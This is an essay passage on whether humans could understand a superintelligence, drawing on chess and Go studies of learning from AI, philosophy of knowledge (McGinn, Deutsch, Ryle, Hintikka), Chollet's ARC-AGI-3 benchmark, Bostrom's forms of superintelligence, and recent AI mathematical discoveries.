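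Most subjects are harder to check than mathematics. Yampolskiy suggests that a chess program could justify a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves, which a person could verify. But a program may also sacrifice its queen for a better position, with no forced win to verify. People can test that kind of judgment by having the program play many games. If an AI recommended an economic policy for the next thirty years, people might have to decide whether to follow it before the AI had a track record on such policies.

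### What chess and Go players learned from machines

Chess gives a direct test of whether experts can learn something new from a superhuman system. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, which the researchers searched for patterns associated with plans lasting several moves. They kept patterns that carried information missing from human games and that another AI program could learn from examples. For each one, they selected chess puzzles whose solution was AlphaZero's move.

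Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They first tried to solve one set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Each had 12 or 16 puzzles in each round. The reported percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
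| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked a knight with its bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the retreat square. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king enough to justify a queen sacrifice later, though the detour looks like a waste of time. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea "clever" and explained why it worked. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles about this concept, but then solved two of four new ones.

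The teaching didn't always work. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's choice in a later puzzle on the same theme. Schut and colleagues concluded that this player had probably not learned the concept, and suggested that more examples might help. The grandmasters also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played a different one.

The AlphaZero study is good evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows, though it was small and had no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier than the earlier ones. The researchers had also discarded ideas that another AI program couldn't learn, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. But the lessons consisted only of move sequences, and a teacher that could talk and answer questions might do better.

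Go players provide evidence on a much larger scale. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. It used the superhuman program KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen instead. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

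The quality of professional Go play had changed little in the 66 years before 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. It then rose sharply. Players also began to depart earlier in the game from known sequences of moves. Before superhuman AI, the first move to depart from a known sequence scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, on average. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.1 points, even though the other moves had also improved by about 0.6 points.

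The professionals might have improved only by memorising the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested this. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, though by then 99% of games had reached a sequence that no one had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, which made a memorised sequence useless. Memorisation therefore can't explain the whole improvement, and the players probably learned some general ideas from the machines.

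The timing is striking, but the researchers don't claim to have shown exactly how AI caused the change. They leave open whether trying new moves made the players better or merely went along with better play. The professionals still haven't caught up with the best programs. A chess student can learn from Kasparov and still lose to him, and people can likewise learn from a superhuman player without learning everything it knows.

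### Concepts that no person could grasp

Chess, Go and mathematics all use concepts that people already had or were able to learn. The strongest claim about incomprehensibility is that a superintelligence would have concepts that no human mind could form. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that thing. A monkey may grasp something that a rat can't, and a person something that a monkey can't. McGinn saw no reason to think that the series ends with people, and he argued that human minds are closed to the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness.

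It's hard to test this idea, because anyone who could describe a concept that people can't understand would already have understood it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey doesn't understand what an electron is, but it doesn't understand the question either. People can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness. This is a reasonable answer to McGinn's example, but there might be other questions that no person has thought to ask.

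Yampolskiy argues for a similar limit. He compares a superintelligence talking to people with an adult telling a small child where babies come from. The child could follow only a greatly simplified or false explanation. He also predicts that people would be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since no one has ever scored that high. But IQ only ranks people against each other, so the figure of 250 has no clear meaning here. The comparison with a child is better, though imperfect, because the child will grow up and understand.

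People have also failed to foresee ideas that they were able to learn. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that humans in the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies of humans in the twentieth. This supports the claim that a superintelligence would be unpredictable, but it counts against inferring that we could not understand its ideas. A child born in the tenth century and brought up in the twentieth could presumably have learned physics like anyone else.

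The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea of closed concepts. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. Part of his case comes from the theory of computation, which holds that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If brains are universal in this way, a superintelligence could differ from people only in speed and memory, and people could make up for both with computers.

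Yampolskiy points out that simpler machines can't do some things at all. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check every possible row of brackets for proper balance, however much time it has, because a long enough row will exceed its memory. Deutsch could reply that a person can extend their memory with paper, and get more paper whenever it runs out.

A harder problem for Deutsch is that people can follow a procedure without understanding it. In a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. He produces the right symbols without knowing what they mean. A person could likewise carry out every step of a superintelligence's reasoning without knowing what it was about. Deutsch's conclusion therefore depends on people being able to form good explanations of what they compute, and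 the universality of computers doesn't establish that.

Even if Deutsch is right that people could understand a superintelligence in principle, they might understand very little of it in practice. If a machine performs 10^15 operations a second, a person with a pencil doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to work through one second of its reasoning. Computers can do the steps faster, but people can think about only a few ideas at a time, and their lives are short.

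Computers can make up for this only if someone can break the explanation into parts small enough for a person to understand. Mathematicians do this with proofs all the time, by proving smaller results and then using them without thinking about the details. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, with its thirteen unproved statements, is an attempt to do the same. People couldn't understand an explanation that required holding thousands of ideas in mind at once, however good their computers were. No one has found an explanation like that, but it isn't clear how a person would recognise one.

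## How a self-improving system differs from a person who knows everything

People often picture a superintelligence as a person who knows everything. Two very different people fit that description:

- **The scholar** knows everything that humans have ever recorded, but thinks at human speed and otherwise has ordinary human abilities.
- **The omniscient person** knows every truth, including those no one has recorded, and everything that follows from them.

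A self-improving system could far outdo a human scholar, because it could think faster, run as many copies and redesign itself. But no system can match an omniscient person, who would have every answer. A superintelligent system is one that does intellectual work much better than people, and it could do that while being ignorant of a great deal.

A self-improving system might not even know everything that an all-knowing person would. Yudkowsky thinks that knowing better than a superintelligence is at least as implausible as predicting, without private information, that Microsoft's share price will rise 20% in six months. But someone who has read a diary that the system has never seen has private information, and may well know better than the system what is in it, just as a company insider can beat the stock market.

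### Knowing the rules without knowing the move

The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best moves in every position, but someone can learn the rules without knowing what those moves are. In 2012, researchers in Moscow finished computing the result of perfect play from every position with seven pieces or fewer, and found forced wins that take more than 500 moves. No grandmaster had known about these wins, even though they follow from rules that every beginner knows. The scholar could look these positions up, but no one has worked out the best first move, so the scholar would have to think about it like anyone else.

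The scholar lacks logical omniscience, which is knowledge of every logical consequence of what one knows. The term comes from a problem in epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains that logicians represent a person's knowledge as the set of situations that the person's information leaves possible. The person knows a statement if it is true in all of those situations. Suppose someone knows that a certain number is 8,633. The prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97 in every possible situation, because arithmetic is the same in all of them. By this definition the person knows the factors, though hardly anyone who read the number could name them.

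The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book shaped the field, pointed out that someone who knows one thing "may fail to see" that it entails another. One later solution separates implicit knowledge, which includes every consequence of what a person knows, from explicit knowledge, which also requires the person to be aware of the statement. In these terms, the scholar implicitly knows countless things that no one has discovered yet.

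Some of those things are spread across different documents. Logicians use the term "distributed knowledge" for what the members of a group would know if they shared everything, and the scholar has this for all of recorded science. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson combined two sets of papers to propose fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. One set reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, and the other that people with Raynaud's tended to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson found no paper that connected the two. A small trial in 1989 found that fish oil helped some patients.

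The scholar would have both sets of papers in memory but would still have to think of putting them together. Ten million papers make about 50 trillion pairs. At one second per pair, considering them all would take 1.6 million years, so the scholar would need some sense of which pairs are worth considering.

A person who knows everything never has to search for an answer. No computer program can reach that position, however often it improves itself. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If someone had a perfect test for this, they could write a program that applies the test to itself, then stops if the test predicts it will run forever and runs forever if the test predicts it will stop. The test would be wrong about this program, so a perfect test can't exist.

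Even if a self-improving system replaced all of its code a million times, it would still be a program, so Turing's theorem would apply to it. It would also need observations and experiments to learn most of the unrecorded facts that the omniscient person already knows. But it could answer a great many questions that people can't.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Proving a theorem or winning a game takes skill as well as facts. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) that no collection of facts adds up to a skill. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't think of the right maxim at the right moment or can't see how to apply it. Further instructions about when to use each maxim won't help, because he would have to apply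 those intelligently too.

Ryle made the same point about reasoning, with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but can't see that one follows from the other. The teacher offers the extra fact that if these premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and adds it to the premises, but still can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher could go on adding facts forever, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw a conclusion. Ryle inferred that a person can be a fool however well informed they are, and the scholar could be such a person.

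Some philosophers, known as intellectualists, reply that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, they answer Ryle by arguing that people can use a fact without first performing another intelligent act. For example, a driver who knows that the light is red can brake without deliberately thinking about it.

Swimming is a harder case for the intellectualists. An instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, correctly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows a fact about how to swim, but might still drown. Many intellectualists answer that the beginner doesn't know the fact in a practical form. One of them, Carlotta Pavese, compares this form to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already carry out.

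Whether Ryle or the intellectualists are right makes little difference for the scholar, because both sides agree that a person can know the facts as a book states them and still be unable to swim. The scholar is missing either some facts in their practical form, as the intellectualists hold, or something other than facts, as Ryle holds.

The dispute brings out an advantage of software, which is that its skills can be copied. In a later book, Ryle wrote that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated", meaning that people can pass on a fact quickly but have to build up a skill through practice. A pianist can't hand over thirty years of practice to a student overnight. But a trained AI model's skills are stored as numbers in a file, so anyone who copies the file copies the skills, including those no one has managed to write down. Training the first model may take months, but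 the millionth copy can play chess or write code as soon as it starts running.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet goes further than Ryle and argues that even skill is the wrong thing to measure. His 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Developers can give a system almost any single skill by supplying enough practice data or building in the answers, so the skill alone reveals little about the system's intelligence. Ord describes Chollet's measure as capability per unit of input, which can include training data, computing power and whatever knowledge the system starts with.

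On this view, the scholar's enormous memory is an input. Passing a law exam by remembering the answers would not show that the scholar is intelligent, but learning an unfamiliar game quickly would. The measure doesn't apply to the omniscient person, because someone who already knows everything has nothing to learn.

Whether an AI system learns more efficiently than a person can depend on whether we count examples or time. AlphaGo Zero needed far more games of Go than anyone could play in a lifetime, so it learned much less from each game than a person does, but it learned much more per day.

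Chollet has also designed tests based on his definition. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of simple puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test compares the number of moves an AI makes on each level with the number made by people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as those people. The best AI model scored 0.51% in March, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July.

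The July score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model did much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense that reasoning when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

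Zeng and colleagues got a larger improvement by having models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% in the ordinary set-up and 95% with this method. They reran the games that went badly and kept the better scores, which must have helped a little. But they didn't change the model, so it had the same knowledge both times. Most of the difference came from how it used what it knew, as Ryle would have expected.

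Newer models then did well with less help. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports a score of 62.7% in September with a standard set-up that lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in December, but only with a special set-up. Measured in moves, that model learned these games as efficiently as a human beginner. The score doesn't account for the vast amount of text the model had already trained on, or for the cost, which was $26,000 for GPT-6 Astra's run in September.

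### What the system has and the scholar lacks

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to his 2014 book, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all.

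The guide compares these improvements to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The scholar has none of these advantages. The scholar doesn't count as a collective superintelligence either, despite having the knowledge of billions of people, because only one person is thinking. *Collective superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Leo and Pablo, also requires the group to vastly outperform every existing cognitive system, which would include companies and universities.

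Bostrom points out that electronic components can be ten million times as fast as neurons. This doesn't make an AI model think ten million times as fast as a person, because the model needs a huge number of steps to produce each word. But a model that wrote 100 words a second would still be 40 times as fast as a person speaking at 150 words a minute.

Making one mind faster is more flexible than adding more minds. In the guide's example, ten people searching the internet for the same fact find it only a little sooner than one person would, while someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time. A single fast mind can also do a group's work by taking the tasks one after another. According to the guide, a group may benefit from its members' different approaches, but one fast mind could try different approaches too.

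A company can train one copy of a model on something new and then replace the other copies with it, whereas human colleagues each have to learn it separately. But today's models usually don't learn permanently from their daily work unless someone saves their notes or trains them again. GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble with the puzzle games shows how much worse a system can perform when it can't keep its own reasoning.

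Working memory is another difference. People can keep only about four unrelated things in mind at once. The scholar remembers every line of every published proof but can think about only a few lines at a time. A leading AI model can take in the text of several long books at once, though it may not use all of it equally well. Its developers can also enlarge this capacity, whereas the scholar can't expand their own working memory, even after reading everything ever written about the brain.

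The power to redesign itself is the system's most important advantage, because it can lead to all the others. Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two. A system that is merely fast, for instance, could use its speed to design one that thinks better. But this takes time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can't swim but can hire a swimming coach. That person knows how to learn to swim, but still can't swim. Similarly, a system that knows how to build a better successor doesn't yet have the successor's abilities.

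Without that improvement in quality, more copies may not help. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford. Whether this is right depends on the problem. Suppose each student has a one-in-a-million chance of having the idea behind a breakthrough, and someone can recognise the idea when it appears. Three million students working independently would then have a 95% chance of finding it. But if no student is capable of having the idea, even a billion would fail. Copies of a single model could do worse than the students even when each copy is capable of having the idea, because they are more likely to think alike.

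### How much research fits into a week

Speed and copying could let an AI system do far more work than the scholar. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a model that is as good as a human researcher and thinks 50 times as fast. In one week, the scholar does one week of work, while each copy does 50. Together, the copies do 5 million weeks of work, or about 96,000 researcher-years.

This assumes that the copies never duplicate each other's work. If the effective number of researchers grows only as the square root of the number of copies, 100,000 copies are equivalent to about 316 independent researchers. At 50 times human speed, they do about 300 researcher-years of work in a week. The table shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption.

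| Useful researchers grow as | Useful researchers among 100,000 copies | Researcher-years in one week |
|---|---|---|
| The number of copies | 100,000 | 96,000 |
| Its three-quarter power | 5,600 | 5,400 |
| Its square root | 316 | 300 |
| Its fourth root | 18 | 17 |
| No growth at all | 1 | 1 |

The evidence on how scientific output scales with the number of scientists is disputed. Using four lists of significant advances, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that output per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much. Taken at face value, this puts science in the bottom row of the table, where extra researchers add nothing.

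Another commenter, who had done experiments on graphene, replied that discoveries had become harder. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple, but a few years later, publishable ones required stacking several sheets without letting them touch in the wrong places. If so, the extra scientists did help, because progress would have slowed without them. The commenter doubted that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and still progress at today's pace. This seems right and suggests the bottom row is too pessimistic, but it doesn't show which of the other rows is correct.

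Even in the top row, the 96,000 years of thinking time are split among copies working simultaneously, so each copy gets a little less than one year. If a problem needs two years of thought in which each step depends on the one before, no number of copies can finish it in a week. The company would need a faster or better model. The example also leaves out time spent waiting for experiments and the supply of chips, which might not be enough to run 100,000 copies at that speed. The same corrections apply to estimates of millions of AI researchers.

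### Patel's puzzle and the unit distance problem

In a 2023 interview with Dario Amodei, Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models had memorised much of what people have written, yet hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice such connections, for example between symptoms and their causes, and find new cures.

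No such person has ever existed, so Patel's comparison was a guess, and probably an optimistic one given the scholar's 50 trillion pairs of papers. The models of 2023 also had disadvantages that the scholar doesn't. They usually answered without working through a problem at length, and they kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Their main training rewarded them for predicting existing text, which gave them little practice at noticing ideas that no one had written down.

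By 2026, AI models were making discoveries. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. In a large square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge is one unit from four others, which makes about two pairs per point because each pair includes two points.

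A finer grid has more pairs of points one unit apart. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge then has 12 others one unit away, which makes six pairs per point. Still finer grids allow more pairs per point, but the number grows very slowly.

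Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He thought that as n increased, the number of pairs per point would eventually stay below any fixed power of n, even one as small as n^0.01. OpenAI's model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed power, arrangements with arbitrarily many points exceed it. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

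The answer followed from axioms that mathematicians accepted before Erdős asked the question, so the scholar would have known it implicitly for 80 years without being able to state it. Hintikka called it "indefensible" to deny something that follows from what one knows. By that standard, believing Erdős's conjecture was indefensible. Hintikka's critics objected to the word because no one could have blamed people for believing the conjecture, since the mistake came from their limited ability to reason.

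The proof shows that a language model can do more than recall what people have recorded, because no one had recorded the answer. The result is hard to dismiss as luck, because GPT-5.6 Sol also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, and in November Levent Alpöge used a different company's model, Anthropic's Claude, to find the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These discoveries came after developers had trained models to reason at length, which suggests that Patel's models were limited by their reasoning rather than their knowledge. But the newer models differed in other ways too, including their training data. Researchers could test the explanation by giving one model different amounts of time to reason about the same problems. They could also measure how much knowledge contributed by training a model without the relevant mathematics and seeing what it could still prove.

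A list of solved problems also doesn't show how often a model fails. A model that solves one open problem in a thousand can make the same headline as one that solves half of them. Success in one field may not carry over to another, as GPT-5.6 Sol's difficulty with simple games showed. Patel's own example was medicine, where a connection still has to be tested after someone notices it. Mathematicians could accept the unit distance result once they had checked the proof, but doctors had to wait three years for a trial of Swanson's idea about fish oil.
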